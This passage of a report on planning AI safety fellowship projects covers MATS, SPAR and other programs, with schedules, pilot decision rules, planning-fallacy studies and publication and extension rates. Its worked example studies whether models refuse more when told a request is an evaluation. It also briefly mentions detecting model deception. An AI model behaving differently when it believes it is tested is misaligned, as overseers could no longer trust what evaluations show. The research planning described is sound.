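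If the project runs late, the fellow first cuts the made-up details, which take two or three days because they require writing and reading 500 extra requests. The fellow then drops the third model, which saves about a day. The irrelevant line and the hand-checking stay, because without them readers would have little reason to believe the result.

### Week by week

The table lists the hours left in a 40-hour week after subtracting the earlier estimates for seminars, the research plan, the talk and the symposium. Week nine is also a day shorter because of Thanksgiving.

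| Week | Project hours | Work | Done by Friday |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Sep 28) | 0, all spent choosing | Try two or three questions by hand | A ranked list and a draft claim |
| 2 (Oct 5) | 37 | One model, 50 requests, automatic scoring | First graph, 200 answers marked by hand |
| 3 (Oct 12) | 37 | Pilot with 300 requests, one model, one hint | Decision to continue or switch |
| 4 (Oct 19) | 37 | All 500 requests in four versions | Finished dataset, read by the fellow |
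| 5 (Oct 26) | 21 | Research plan, first full runs | Plan handed in, last day to switch |
| 6 (Nov 2) | 37 | Other two models, start writing | Results section with gaps marked |
| 7 (Nov 9) | 37 | Experiments to fill the gaps | Last new experiment started |
| 8 (Nov 16) | 37 | Repeat failed runs, finish the draft | Full draft with the mentor |
| 9 (Nov 23) | 32 | Revise, prepare poster or talk | Slides or poster ready |
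| 10 (Nov 30) | 8 | Practice, symposium, tidy the code | Blog post or paper draft, and code |

In week two, a second model marks each answer as a refusal or not. It should see only the answer, because the line about an evaluation might affect its scoring and produce a false version of the effect the fellow is looking for.

The decision on October 16 needs a rule that the fellow and mentor agree on beforehand. The one suggested earlier, to stop if refusal rates differ by less than five points across 100 pairs, is too crude for this project. Suppose the hint changes the outcome for a share *d* of the requests, some in each direction. For small effects, the standard error of the difference in refusal rates across *n* requests is then roughly

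√(d / n)

If *d* is 10%, the standard error is 3.2 points for 100 requests and 1.8 points for 300. With 100 requests and a cutoff of five points, the fellow would drop a real five-point effect half the time. With 300 requests and a cutoff of three points, that falls to about 13%, and a hint that does nothing would pass only about 5% of the time. A coding agent can draft the extra 200 requests, and reading them takes an afternoon or so. All 300 requests become part of the 500, so no work is lost. The 200 added in week four are also a fairer test of the effect, since they played no part in the decision to continue.

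If the pilot fails, the fellow tries the next question on the list from week one and has time for two more one-week pilots before October 30. A fellow with no signal by then should stop running pilots and write up the fallback result with all three models.

The fellow starts writing in week six and spends week seven filling the gaps they find in the draft. After November 13 they repeat runs that crashed or contained a bug but start no new experiments. This is hard to stick to, because a new experiment on an existing model may take only an afternoon. But each new result also changes a graph, a paragraph and a slide, and it arrives while the mentor is reading a draft that doesn't contain it. The fellow sends the draft on November 20 because a mentor in the United States may well be away the following week.

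### The dates a program sets

MATS sets two dates during the term, one for the research plan and one for the symposium. The research plan was due halfway through the program in winter 2023-24 and about a month into a ten-week program in summer 2024, according to MATS's *Program Overview*. In its call for autumn 2026, MATS again set the deadline at the midpoint.

The earlier date suits the plan above, since the fellow would hand it in a week after the pilot. That date would suit a stream that explores for five weeks much less well, because its fellows might soon drop the question they describe.

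According to Rocket and colleagues, ten MATS alumni graded the winter 2023-24 plans out of 100, with up to 20 points for the risk, 40 for the *theory of change* (how the research would help reduce that risk) and 40 for the project. The median scores were 15, 32 and 32, and the median total was 76.

The first two parts of the plan, which explained why the work mattered, were worth 60 of the 100 points. A plan with full marks for those parts and half marks for the project would have scored 80, which is above the median, even if nobody could have finished the project in time. The weighting makes more sense given the plan's use in funding applications. Fellows reused parts of it to apply to the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker that supports work on long-term risks, and 30 of the 42 who applied got money. But a good grade doesn't show that the schedule is realistic.

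MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* (both are names for the research plan) checks whether the grades predicted anything in three later cohorts, with between 72 and 100 fellows in each comparison. The correlation between a fellow's plan score and the number of papers they later published was 0.03, −0.04 and 0.04, which is effectively zero. The correlation with mentors' ratings was 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06. In groups this small, chance alone often produces correlations of up to about 0.2 in either direction, so the apparent decline may not mean anything. MATS concludes that the plan is worth keeping because it makes fellows decide things by a deadline, but that its score is a poor measure of how they are doing.

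It seems better to write the plan more for the mentor than for the graders. The claim, the smallest publishable result, the fallback and the list of cuts would fit on one page, and the mentor could hold the fellow to them.

The symposium also limits how much a project can cover. In winter 2023-24 fellows gave ten-minute talks, which is enough time to explain one claim with two or three graphs. The fellow in the example would show refusal rates for the four versions, the same graph for the other two models, and a few requests. The audience gave each talk up to 50 points for what the fellow had done, 30 for why they did it and 20 for style. More recent cohorts have presented posters, which hold about as much.

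Conference deadlines mostly fall outside the main program, but they affect how fellows plan. During the 2024 extension, which began on April 1, papers were due on May 22 for NeurIPS and on May 29 for an interpretability workshop at ICML, another large machine learning conference. MATS found that these dates shaped what fellows worked on, and that many would have benefited from planning around them earlier. Fellows whose papers weren't ready for NeurIPS could submit a shorter version to the workshop a week later.

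A fellow who finished the main program on March 15 had almost ten weeks until the NeurIPS deadline, so the sensible goal for week ten was a draft with a short list of missing experiments. Most fellows seem to have fallen short of that goal. In the same survey, they said that by the end of the ten weeks they had only begun to build momentum and were far from having results strong enough to publish.

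LASR Labs does schedule the paper submission within the term. In 2024, each team of four had eleven weeks left after choosing its project. That is 1,760 working hours for one paper, about six times what the fellow in the table has.

### Why plans run late

People are bad at predicting when they will finish work, even work they know well. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, phoned 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo who were finishing their honors theses and asked when they would hand them in. On average, the students predicted 33.9 days. The theses took an average of 55.5 days, excluding those of four students who still hadn't finished two semesters later. Only 11 of the 37 met their best estimate.

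The students had also predicted when they would finish if everything went as badly as it possibly could. These predictions averaged 48.6 days, which was still a week too early, and fewer than half of the students finished by their own worst-case date.

The undergraduates took 1.64 times as long to finish their theses as they had predicted. If the main experiments in the table, planned for weeks four to seven, overran by the same factor, they would end in the middle of week ten, during the symposium. To finish on time at that rate, a fellow would have to plan only 61% of the work that seems to fit. Halving the scope leaves a little more room. The factor is a rough guide at best, because the undergraduates had other courses and no firm deadline for the thesis.

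In a second study, 62 students described school assignments with a due date. On average they expected to finish in 5.9 days, took 11.0, and had 12.9 days before the work was due. Most met the deadline, but they used nearly all the time available. Buehler and colleagues then gave 123 students a computer assignment that took about an hour, with a deadline of either one week or two. Students given one week finished after 4.3 days on average, and those given two weeks finished after 9.1.

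A fellowship is more like these assignments than like the theses. Almost everyone will have a talk ready on the last day, so fellows who fall behind will skip experiments and check their results less thoroughly. Intermediate dates probably help for the same reason the one-week deadline did, as long as the fellow owes something to another person on each of them. A graph due in the mentor's inbox on the afternoon of October 16 is much harder to ignore than a plan to finish the pilot by that date.

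People seem to keep making this mistake, even though they know their past projects ran late, because they think mostly about their plan for the new one. Buehler and colleagues asked students to think aloud while predicting when they would finish. About 71% of their thoughts were about the work going according to plan, 7% were about earlier projects, and only 3% were about possible problems. When students did remember being late, they tended to blame something temporary that wouldn't happen again.

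In the experiment with the computer assignment, some students first had to describe a realistic way they might finish as close to the deadline as they usually did. On average, they then predicted 7.0 days and took 7.0, and 60% finished on time, compared with 29% of those who got no such instructions. Remembering past projects didn't help much on its own. Even the better predictions missed by about two days on average, the same as everyone else's, but they were as likely to be too late as too early. A fellow who uses this method should get a less biased finish date, but won't learn which week will go wrong.

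It also helps to ask someone else for an estimate, such as a research manager who has watched twenty projects. People in the last study tended to overestimate how long others would take, but the fellow loses little by planning for an estimate that is a bit too long.

In *Backward planning*, Wiese, Buehler and Griffin (2016) tested the common advice to start from the end and work back. In all four experiments, people who planned backward predicted later finishing times than people who planned forward. The fourth also tracked when people actually finished, and the backward planners' predictions were less optimistic. The tasks were everyday ones, so the effect may differ in size for research. Still, it takes no extra work to fill in the table above from December 4 upward.

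Wiese and colleagues also review the older remedies. Predicting from the record of similar projects has worked for large construction projects, but it needs a set of comparable cases. Splitting a task into smaller parts and listing what might go wrong have both had mixed results. Some studies found that making a detailed plan made people more optimistic, which is a real objection to a ten-row table like the one above. The table is useful mainly because it sets dates for the fellow to compare the plan with actual progress, and the list of cuts matters more than the rows.

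In research on predictions, people are also better at estimating how many hours a task will take than when they will finish it, because most delays come from everything else they have to do. Full-time fellows should therefore be more punctual than students, but programs have interruptions of their own. One fellow in winter 2023-24 said that each strategy discussion took about half a day, including the reading. Four discussions would take 16 hours, about three times the five hours allowed in the estimate behind the table.

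### What university projects have in common with this one

Universities have run short research projects for much longer than AI safety programs have, and their schedules look similar. Tufts University suggests a six-week framework for its summer research scholars. Mentor and student settle the question, scope and any ethics or data approvals before the summer. The student gets to know the material in week one and should produce something small, such as a data plan, in week two. Mentor and student review the scope in week three, turn to analysis in week four, and use the last two weeks for the poster or paper and the final presentation. Crossley and Maini suggest an outline by week three and a draft of the methods section by week six.

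The early work product and the scope review carry over well. They appear in the table as the first graph in week two and the decision in week three. Early writing carries over too, although the fellow in the example writes up the results first because the methods are short and could still change.

Experiments on AI models differ from other research mainly in speed. A student who interviews people or grows cells has to collect the data before analyzing it, so data collection naturally stops when analysis begins in week four. A fellow experimenting on AI models can have data on the second afternoon and collect more at any time, so the fellow has to choose a stopping point. The date for the last new experiment is therefore probably more important in AI research, even though each experiment takes less time.

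A company may also release a new model in week six, and readers will ask whether the result holds for it. The fellow should settle the list of models on the decision date and add a new one only if the existing code runs on it unchanged. In this example, adding a model would take about a day and cost about $150.

Crossley and Maini say that an undergraduate project can reproduce published results, and that supervisors may need to put clear, solid methods ahead of groundbreaking findings so that non-specialists can mark the work. A fellow who wants a paper needs something new, but reproducing a published result is still a good way to spend part of week two because it shows whether the code works before the fellow relies on it.

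Tufts puts approvals before the project starts, and fellows could do this more often. The example project involves sending thousands of harmful requests to models, and a commercial provider might suspend the account as a result. The fellow can use open-weight models instead, or ask the provider for permission in week one.

### The same question for a part-time team

Now suppose three SPAR fellows take on the question, each working 10 hours a week for the thirteen weeks of the spring 2026 round, for a total of 130 hours per person. An hour with the mentor and an hour with the team every week take up 26 of those hours. According to SPAR's *Mentor*, fellows must also complete a midterm and a final report. The program ends with a Demo Day, where teams present to AI safety organizations. If the reports and Demo Day take each fellow ten hours, the team has about 280 hours left for the project,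 almost exactly what the full-time fellow has.

A team of three will get less done than its total hours suggest. If each person spends two hours a week getting back into the work and keeping up with the other two, about 200 hours are left. Teams may also plan worse. *Is your time always running out?* (Jarrett, 2005) describes two studies by Buehler and his colleagues in which groups of business students were even more optimistic about finishing times than individuals were. The team should therefore promise much less than it expects to finish.

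| | One full-time fellow | Three fellows at 10 hours a week |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the question | Fellow and mentor, week 1 | Mentor, before the term |
| Scope | 500 requests, two hints, three models | 300 requests, one hint, two models |
| Decision date | End of week 3 | End of week 4 |
| Last new experiment starts | End of week 7 | End of week 9 |
| Full draft to mentor | End of week 8 | End of week 11 |
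| Result | Paper draft or blog post | Blog post and code |
| Fallback | Limit on the size of the effect, and the requests | The checked requests and one model's results |
| First cut | Made-up details | Second model |

The team's claim is that two models refuse more often when a line says the request is part of an evaluation, and that an irrelevant line doesn't have the same effect. This is the same as the full-time fellow's smallest publishable result, but tested on fewer requests. If the project goes well, the team can add a third model or the made-up details, but the plan doesn't depend on either.

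One person writes and reads the requests, another writes the code that sends them and saves the answers, and the third checks the scoring and builds the irrelevant lines. The second and third may end up waiting for the first. For someone who works on Tuesdays and Saturdays, a question that takes three days to answer can use up half a week. The mentor can prevent most of this waiting by supplying twenty sample requests on the first day, which everyone can use until the real ones are ready.

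By the end of week four the team has put in roughly 95 hours, somewhat less than the full-time fellow has by October 16, counting the week the fellow spent choosing a question. That should be enough for the pilot, because the mentor has already picked the team's question. But the team has no list of other questions if the pilot fails, so the mentor should bring a second one to the first meeting, ideally one that uses the same requests, such as whether the hint changes how much detail a model gives when it does answer.

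The team starts no new experiments after April 17, which leaves four weeks to check results and write them up, one more than the full-time fellow has. Many SPAR participants are students, and many of those students have exams in late April or May. Two members could each lose a week to exams and the third could still finish the write-up. If the team ran experiments until May, the same exams would leave no time to check the results.

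## How many projects end in a published result?

Programs have reported that anywhere from 14% to 100% of their fellows produce a published result. Most of the spread comes from what each program counted and how long it waited before counting. A *published result* can be a peer-reviewed paper, a preprint (a paper put online before review), a blog post or released code. A fellow can write a blog post in the last week of the term, while a conference paper may take another year.

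### What MATS's records show

*Do application features predict post-program publications?* gives the most detailed figures. It matches MATS fellows to a tracker of alumni papers and citations, and counts those with at least one publication. The tracker counts papers, so it probably leaves out blog posts. The analysis is one of 31, all without a named author, that MATS (2026) generated on May 10 while redesigning its admissions. The comparison of research plan grades with later papers is from the same set.

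Each fellow appears once, under the last part of the program they took part in, so someone who stayed for the extension appears only in the extension column.

| Cohort | Main program only | With extension | All fellows in the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (winter 2023-24) | 14 of 26 (54%) | 19 of 25 (76%) | 33 of 51 (65%) |
| 6 (summer 2024) | 26 of 42 (62%) | 31 of 33 (94%) | 57 of 75 (76%) |
| 7 (winter 2024-25) | 19 of 27 (70%) | 37 of 46 (80%) | 56 of 73 (77%) |
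| 8 (summer 2025) | 10 of 21 (48%) | 47 of 75 (63%) | 57 of 96 (59%) |
| 9 (winter 2026) | 12 of 87 (14%) | – | 12 of 87 (14%) |

In MATS cohorts 5 to 8, 203 of 295 fellows (69%) had published something by May 2026. Extension fellows published at a higher rate in every cohort, 75% overall compared with 60% for fellows who did only the main program. But MATS chose extension fellows partly for the quality of their work, so the extra months probably explain only some of the gap. The groups are also small enough that if three more of cohort 8's main-program-only fellows had published, that group's rate would be 62% instead of 48%.

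Only 12 of the 87 fellows in MATS cohort 9 had a publication about two months after their twelve weeks ended. Some of the 12 may have started their papers before MATS, since two months is little time to finish, write up and post a new one. The Team Shard pair from early 2026, who finished their paper after the term, may well be among the other 75.

Each cohort in the last column had longer to publish than the one below it. Cohort 8 had had under nine months since the main program ended, cohort 7 about fourteen and cohort 6 about twenty. This suggests that few fellows publish a paper within two months, more than half do so within nine, and about three quarters within fourteen. After that the rate seems to level off. These estimates are rough because each cohort had different fellows and mentors, and many of cohort 8's extension fellows were probably still in their extension when MATS counted.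 Still, it would be unusual for a fellow to have a paper by the last day of a ten-week term.

The records are also incomplete. The table has only 51 of the 63 fellows in the winter 2023-24 cohort. It includes only 25 of the 36 who stayed for that extension, but nearly all of the other 27, who must have left after the main program. Some of the 12 missing fellows may have come back for a later cohort and been listed there instead. The winter cohort's publication rate would be 52% if none of the 12 published and 71% if all of them did. Coverage of summer 2025 is much better, at 96 of 98 fellows.

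Nobody seems to have checked the analysis closely. A second table has slightly different counts for cohorts 7 and 9, and cohort 9 is described in the text as having had about six months to publish, although its term had begun only about four months earlier. These errors hardly change the percentages, but they are a reason not to rely on differences of a few percentage points.

MATS also tested how well application data predicted who would publish. Given one fellow who had published and one who hadn't, its model scored the published fellow higher 72% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This overstates how well the model would predict for new applicants, because MATS tested it on the same fellows it had fitted it to. In cohorts 8 and 9, the strongest predictor was the reviewers' score for the applicant's existing publication record. So each cohort's publication rate depends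 partly on whom MATS admitted, and a mentor whose fellow has never written a paper should expect a lower chance of publication than the table shows.

### What alumni report

In 2024, MATS also surveyed alumni of its first four programs, which ran from winter 2021-22 to summer 2023. Of the 72 who responded, 68% had published alignment research during or since MATS. The most common kind of publication, at 45%, was a post on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers discuss their work. Much of the 68% therefore reflects publications that are considerably easier to achieve than a conference paper.

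The 72 respondents were only 46% of the alumni, which puts the total at about 157. About 49 respondents (68%) had published. If none of the other 85 alumni had, the true rate would be 31%, and if all of them had, it would be 85%. Neither extreme is likely, but the survey alone can't narrow the range. People whose research went well were probably more likely to answer, since they have more to report and may feel more warmly towards the program, so the true rate is probably below 68%.

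MATS surveyed alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and analyzed 106 of the 123 responses. Based on the percentages for each cohort, about 64% of those 106 respondents had published something since MATS, and about 33% had a paper at a top conference. But 33 of the 106 were from the summer 2025 cohort, which was finishing its main program that quarter. Without them, the figures are 77% and 40%.

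MATS counted blank survey answers as "no," which lowers these figures. Alumni chose whether to respond, which probably raises them, and MATS advises reading the results as an upper bound.

Comparing the survey with the records gives some idea of the response bias. All ten respondents from the winter 2023-24 cohort had published, compared with 65% of that cohort in the records. A random draw of ten from the 51 fellows in the table would give that result less than 1% of the time. Either alumni who had published were more likely to answer, or respondents counted blog posts that the tracker leaves out. In the next two cohorts, 74% and 73% of respondents had published, close to the 76% and 77% in the records about eight months later. The bias may be worst among older alumni, because those who left the field have had more time to lose touch with MATS.

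Comparing the survey with the May 2026 records also illustrates the time lag. Among the summer 2025 fellows labeled with the extension, 33% of survey respondents reported a publication, and 63% of the whole group had one in the records.

Between these surveys, MATS studied one group in more detail, the 36 fellows in its spring 2024 extension. According to MATS, about 75% of them published in some form, including blog posts and code. It is less clear how many had a peer-reviewed paper, because MATS gives two figures. In the summary, it writes that conferences accepted work from 57% of those who had published, or 43% of all the fellows (about 15 people). In the body, it writes that 57% of the whole cohort published a peer-reviewed paper (about 21 people).

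Neither 57% of 27 (15.4) nor 57% of 36 (20.5) is a whole number, so the percentages may be based on a smaller group. Only 16 fellows, most of them based in the London office, answered the survey at the end of the extension, and 18 took part in the follow-up about five months later. MATS staff could have looked up the others' papers, but they don't describe doing so. The safest reading is that roughly half of the extension fellows had a peer-reviewed paper within five months, though the real figure could easily be ten points higher or lower.

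About a third of the same fellows had output that fell short of their own expectations, about a third met them, and about a third exceeded them. Only a quarter had published nothing, so some who did publish still fell short of what they had hoped for. A publication rate doesn't show whether a project was narrowed until it was publishable but no longer answered the question the fellow had cared about.

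### Claims without a count

In its call for the cohorts starting in May and July 2026, Anthropic wrote, "In our previous cohorts, over 80% of fellows produced papers." A later version, which the University of Chicago reproduces in a listing for its graduate students, limits the claim to "one of our earlier cohorts."

*This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*, an article on the technology careers site Built In, attributes the "over 80%" figure to the first cohort. If that cohort had the planned 10 to 15 people, the figure means at least 9 of 10 or 13 of 15, and one fellow's outcome changes the rate by 7 to 10 percentage points. More than 200 people have now been through the program, so the figure would describe fewer than one in ten of them.

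The first cohort also had six months, and fellows now have four. Anthropic could have narrowed the wording for an innocent reason, such as later fellows not yet having had time to finish, or because later cohorts did worse. The change alone doesn't favor either explanation. "Produced" could also mean a finished draft, a preprint or a paper accepted by a conference.

Even so, a rate around 80% for the first cohort is believable, given full-time work, generous funding for computing and the stated goal that every fellow produce a paper. But mentors can't use that figure to predict the outcome of a ten-week project with an hour or two of supervision a week.

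SPAR tells applicants on its web page *Research program for AI risks* that most projects "result in papers," and elsewhere that most lead to published papers or preprints with fellows as co-authors. The claim covers all SPAR projects, but the page gives no count, date or method.

During the fall 2025 round of SPAR, Kairos, which runs the program, reported that it had supported more than 800 people and produced more than 50 publications. That round had 80 projects and 309 fellows, or 3.9 fellows per project. As a rough estimate, if all 800 people were fellows from earlier rounds with teams of the same size, they would have worked on about 207 projects, and 50 publications would equal 24% of that number.

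A more generous reading is that the 800 include the fall 2025 round and one mentor per project. Without that round, there would be 411 people on about 85 earlier projects, and 50 publications would be a rate of 59%. So "most" could be true, but only if nearly every assumption favors SPAR. SPAR's growth also temporarily lowers any publication rate, because newer projects have had less time to publish. The number of projects nearly doubled between the previous round and fall 2025, so many of the earlier projects were also fairly recent.

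A part-time team can plausibly end up with a paper because the mentor is often already working on the question, and can add experiments after the term and publish with the fellows as co-authors. That is a success for the mentor, but it doesn't show that three students working ten hours a week can write a paper in thirteen weeks.

Kairos could use an existing method to estimate what share of SPAR projects end in a published paper. To count how many participants had gone on to full-time jobs in AI safety, it had an AI agent search for people from all its past programs and then checked each match by hand, which produced a list of around 80. The same method would find papers, and SPAR already has a list of projects to compare them against.

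### Fellows or projects?

Nearly all of these figures count people, but a mentor deciding how big to make a project needs to know how often projects succeed. The two rates can differ. Suppose ten fellows work alone and four of them publish, while another 20 work in teams of four and four of the five teams publish. Then 20 of 30 people have published (67%), but only 8 of 15 projects have (53%). Any program in which larger teams publish more often will have a higher publication rate when it counts people than when it counts projects.

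Fellows often share papers. Anthropic's job page lists three past projects and names two fellows for each, so counting by fellow would turn three papers into six successes. At MATS, the median number of papers per fellow in each group implies a combined count of at least 287. A few months later, MATS reported more than 215 publications in total from its 631 alumni. Many of the 287 must be the same paper counted for two or more fellows, or papers that MATS leaves out of its own total.

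LASR Labs counts by team. In 2023, four of its five groups got papers into workshops at NeurIPS or into ICLR, another large machine learning conference. LASR Labs reports that NeurIPS workshops accepted all five papers from summer 2024. Workshops are smaller meetings attached to a conference, and their standards are usually lower than the main conference's. LASR Labs says that the main NeurIPS conference accepted half of the spring 2025 cohort's papers. It advertises three NeurIPS 2025 papers, which would be half if the cohort wrote six.

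Those are the best project-level rates available, but they come from the program most likely to have high ones, since every LASR team works full-time towards a paper from the start. LASR gives rates for only some cohorts, and its latest call gives highlights instead. Still, the results probably show that a full-time team can usually finish a workshop paper in about three months if the project was chosen for that purpose.

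AI Safety Camp makes it possible to count projects in a less favorable setting. AI Safety Camp keeps an open spreadsheet of papers, posts and software from its first nine editions, and asks alumni to add anything missing. The ninth edition had 130 participants in 26 projects, according to AI Safety Camp. Sixteen of those teams are in the spreadsheet. Here is what they had to show:

| Ninth edition of AI Safety Camp | Projects | Share of 26 |
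|---|---|---|
| At least one paper, published or under review | 2 | 8% |
| Blog posts, software or other public work, but no paper | 8 | 31% |
| A public draft of a paper | 1 | 4% |
| Only a note that something is coming | 5 | 19% |
| Not in the spreadsheet | 10 | 38% |

About 38% of the projects had released something, and the share would rise to 62% if every promised release in the list appeared. Both numbers are probably too low, because a team that published later may not have updated its entry. One team's entry only advises readers to subscribe to a member's posts to hear when the results come out, and entries like that often go unchanged whether or not the results appear.

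Publication is also the wrong target for some of the camp's projects. AI Safety Camp's list of outputs from its tenth edition, held from January to April 2025, includes a group that handed out flyers in San Francisco several days a week for three months and another that was building a course on legal liability for AI systems. Among the research projects, a 23-member team reported intermediate results on how models handle numerical data, and another team planned three or more papers but had not yet trained its model.

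The most instructive entry is from a team that wanted to work on controlling untrustworthy AI systems but decided that this needed too much infrastructure. They instead tested whether simple classifiers could detect deception from a model's internal activity. Because they started with a small question, they submitted a workshop paper after about a month and a half, then spent the next two months on extensions.

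None of these counts includes projects that fellows dropped along the way. A fellow who gave up one question in week four and published on another appears as one success out of one project.

### Would the paper exist without the project?

A fellow's published paper may also have nothing to do with the fellowship. Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* offers the clearest evidence of how often this happens. Arb, a research consultancy, had some reason to be generous, because the camp's organizers commissioned the assessment and one of Arb's co-founders is a camp alumnus. But besides asking alumni, Arb looked up 101 participants from the fourth, fifth and sixth editions and checked what they had written.

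Of the 101 participants, 67 had written something about AI or AI safety, counting forum posts, and 48 had a publication. Arb found 21 people who had published nothing on the subject before the camp but had published something afterwards, leaving out the camp project and any work that followed from it. These 21 would be among the 48 even if their camp projects had produced nothing, so for at least 44% of the participants with a publication, having one isn't evidence that the camp project succeeded. The share is probably higher, since some of the other 27 had published before the camp.

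MATS's figures have the same weakness. MATS counts any tracked publication after the program, and many alumni go on to doctorates or research jobs where they would be writing papers anyway. A paper from someone's second year at a company would count as a result of the ten-week project they did two years before. This matters most for older cohorts, but counts for recent cohorts miss papers that are still in progress.

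A project may have contributed little to a paper on the same subject. According to a note in AI Safety Camp's spreadsheet, Justin Shovelain estimated that about a quarter of the work on one listed post took place as part of the camp. Beside another entry, an organizer remarks that the writer was already working on the topic and would probably have produced about as much without the camp. Papers can also appear long after a project starts. A team that met at the first camp in early 2018 released its paper in December 2020, and NeurIPS accepted it for 2021. A follow-up after one year would have missed it.

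In MATS's 2024 alumni survey, 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. "Possibly" is a weak claim, and many respondents liked the program they were judging. Fewer gave more specific answers, with 10% saying MATS had sped up the publication by more than six months, 14% saying by one to six months, and 8% saying the quality was much higher than it would otherwise have been.

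Arb's work also shows how much a survey's results can differ from a check of the records. Four of the 24 people who answered its survey (17%) thought the camp had been pivotal in getting them into alignment research. If it had not been pivotal for any of the roughly 225 people who didn't reply, the rate would be under 2%. When Arb examined the careers of 101 people itself, it judged that 8 of them (8%) had plausibly changed direction because of the camp. These figures are about careers, but who replies can skew a survey about papers in the same way.

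The easiest remedy would be for a program to record every project once its research question is set, around week three, and then check for a result from that project after one year and again after two. A link to the paper, post or code would be enough to show that the result exists, and the fellow could say in a sentence whether it answered the original question. For a program with a hundred fellows, this would take a few days of staff time a year.

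### Outside AI safety

Comparable publication rates for students in ordinary summer research placements are hard to find. Swansea University's *Research Papers 2025* describes an eight-week placement, supported by Google DeepMind, in which each intern did a research project with a senior researcher. Writing a paper was optional, but many interns wrote one, and the program's own staff lightly reviewed the papers.

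Swansea gives no count. A paper reviewed only by program staff is also closer to a MATS symposium poster than to a conference publication, and the interns were preparing for postgraduate study, while many MATS fellows already have postgraduate degrees. Even an exact rate from Swansea would therefore be a poor benchmark for MATS.

Internships at AI companies would be a better comparison for MATS, since interns there often work full-time on experiments with an experienced researcher. But companies announce interns' papers and have little reason to report how many interns didn't write one. Without that number, we can't tell whether MATS's 69% is high or low for capable people with a few months of full-time work and good supervision.

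## How often are projects extended, changed or dropped?

Many MATS fellows publish only after an extension, so a mentor deciding how much a project should attempt needs to know how likely an extension is. MATS publishes enough figures to make a reasonable estimate. No program seems to publish how many projects change direction or stop, so that evidence comes mostly from fellows' and organizers' own accounts.

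### Who gets an extension

Of the 63 fellows in MATS's winter 2023-24 cohort, 50 applied for a four-month extension. MATS accepted 36, or 72% of the applicants and 57% of the cohort. It later offered winter 2026 applicants a possible extension of four to six months, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. MATS now accepts roughly 80% of extension applicants, for six to twelve months.

The criteria have changed too. In 2024 MATS considered the mentor's endorsement, the grade for the research plan, and whether the fellow had raised money elsewhere, usually from the Long-Term Future Fund or Open Philanthropy. Rocket and colleagues explain that a grant gave MATS an outside opinion on the research. Fellows also needed the money, and those who used the London office were billed for it individually.

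MATS has since dropped the funding requirement and now pays fellows itself, at $7,680 a month during the extension plus $8,000 for computing. It grants extensions based on the mentor's endorsement and an anonymous review of work from the main program.

This probably explains why more fellows now apply. In January 2026, MATS said that about 75% of all fellows continue. If it accepts 80% of applicants, then about 94% of fellows must be applying, up from 79% in 2024. Raising the acceptance rate from 72% to 80% would by itself have increased the share who continue from 57% to 63%. The rest of the increase comes from more fellows applying.

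MATS gave a higher figure in its call for autumn 2026, writing that over 80% of fellows receive an extension. With 80% of extension applicants accepted, that would require nearly every fellow to apply, so MATS may have been loosely citing the rate for applicants. Three in four is a safer estimate for mentors to use.

The May 2026 admissions analysis allows a rough check because MATS labeled each fellow with the last part of the program they did. The shares in the table are inferred from those labels, and MATS doesn't report them.

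| Cohort | Fellows in the records | Labeled with the extension | Inferred share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023-24 | 51 | 25 | 49% |
| Summer 2024 | 75 | 33 | 44% |
| Winter 2024-25 | 73 | 46 | 63% |
| Summer 2025 | 96 | 75 | 78% |

The inferred share for winter 2023-24 is eight points too low because the records are incomplete, and the summer 2024 figure may be too low for the same reason. But an error of that size couldn't explain a rise from 44% to 78%, and the summer 2025 figure is close to the 75% that MATS gives.

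### What fellows do with the extra months

According to MATS, almost all the 2024 extension fellows stayed to continue their research, because after ten weeks they were still "far from having strong results for publication." They described the main program as a time for meeting new ideas, learning how people in the field talk and starting a project. The extension had fewer events, so they could finish the experiments and write the paper. One fellow, Sara Price, thought it was the most valuable part of MATS because she had more time to explore and could work with people from other streams.

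All 36 extension fellows worked full-time and none left early, but their projects may have been less stable. MATS let fellows choose their own direction during the extension and doesn't report how many kept their question from the main program, so the number of extended projects could be 36 or considerably fewer.

About a third of the fellows fell short of their own goals. If that figure comes from the 18 who answered the later survey, it represents six people. The share among all 36 could then be anywhere from 17% to 67%, depending on how many of those who didn't reply also fell short.

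A project probably also gains less from a month of the extension than from a month of the main program. Mentors meet their fellows less often, and alumni advise newcomers to agree in advance on how much contact to expect. Fellows found research managers more helpful than during the main program, partly because they saw so little of their mentors. Some fellows felt isolated or struggled with motivation.

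Job searches also take time from projects and can end them early. The Team Shard fellow from early 2026 advises leaving applications until the extension, since he thinks they take at least a day a week, or about five weeks of work over six months. Fellows are right to spend the time, because three of the 18 who answered the 2024 follow-up survey had no paid work five months after the program. The Team Shard fellow guessed that 10% to 15% of his cohort received job offers during the main program or shortly afterwards, and he says MATS is happy for people to cut the extension short for a full-time job.

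### Do extensions rescue projects?

Extension fellows publish more often than others, 75% compared with 60%. A gap would exist even if the extra months made no difference, as long as MATS extended the better projects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of projects look promising in the last week, and that 80% of those will lead to a paper with or without an extension, compared with 40% of the rest. MATS extends 90% of the promising projects and half of the others, or 74% of all projects. The publication rate is then 69% for extended projects and 49% for the others, a 20-point gap even though the extension has no effect.

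There are some reasons to think that MATS doesn't do a good job of choosing which projects to extend. In winter 2023-24, mentors rated how strongly they believed each fellow should receive support to continue, and Rocket and colleagues report an average of 8.1 out of 10. Ratings that high can't separate many strong projects from weak ones. The research plan grades hardly predicted later papers. And a program that accepts four in five applicants must be letting through plenty of middling projects.

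Fellows' accounts also suggest that the extra time matters. If most of them really had no publishable results after ten weeks, many projects would have ended there without an extension, because fellows who start new jobs have little time for old experiments. The extension probably turns many half-finished projects into papers, but it is harder to say whether it saves failing ones.

MATS could fairly easily test whether extensions rescue projects that would otherwise fail. Before announcing its extension decisions, it could ask each mentor how likely the project is to produce a paper with six more months and without them. A year later, it could compare those estimates with what happened. Suppose mentors thought some of the extended projects were unlikely to produce a paper without more time. If those projects did much better than the mentors' estimates without an extension, that would be evidence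 that the extensions rescued them.

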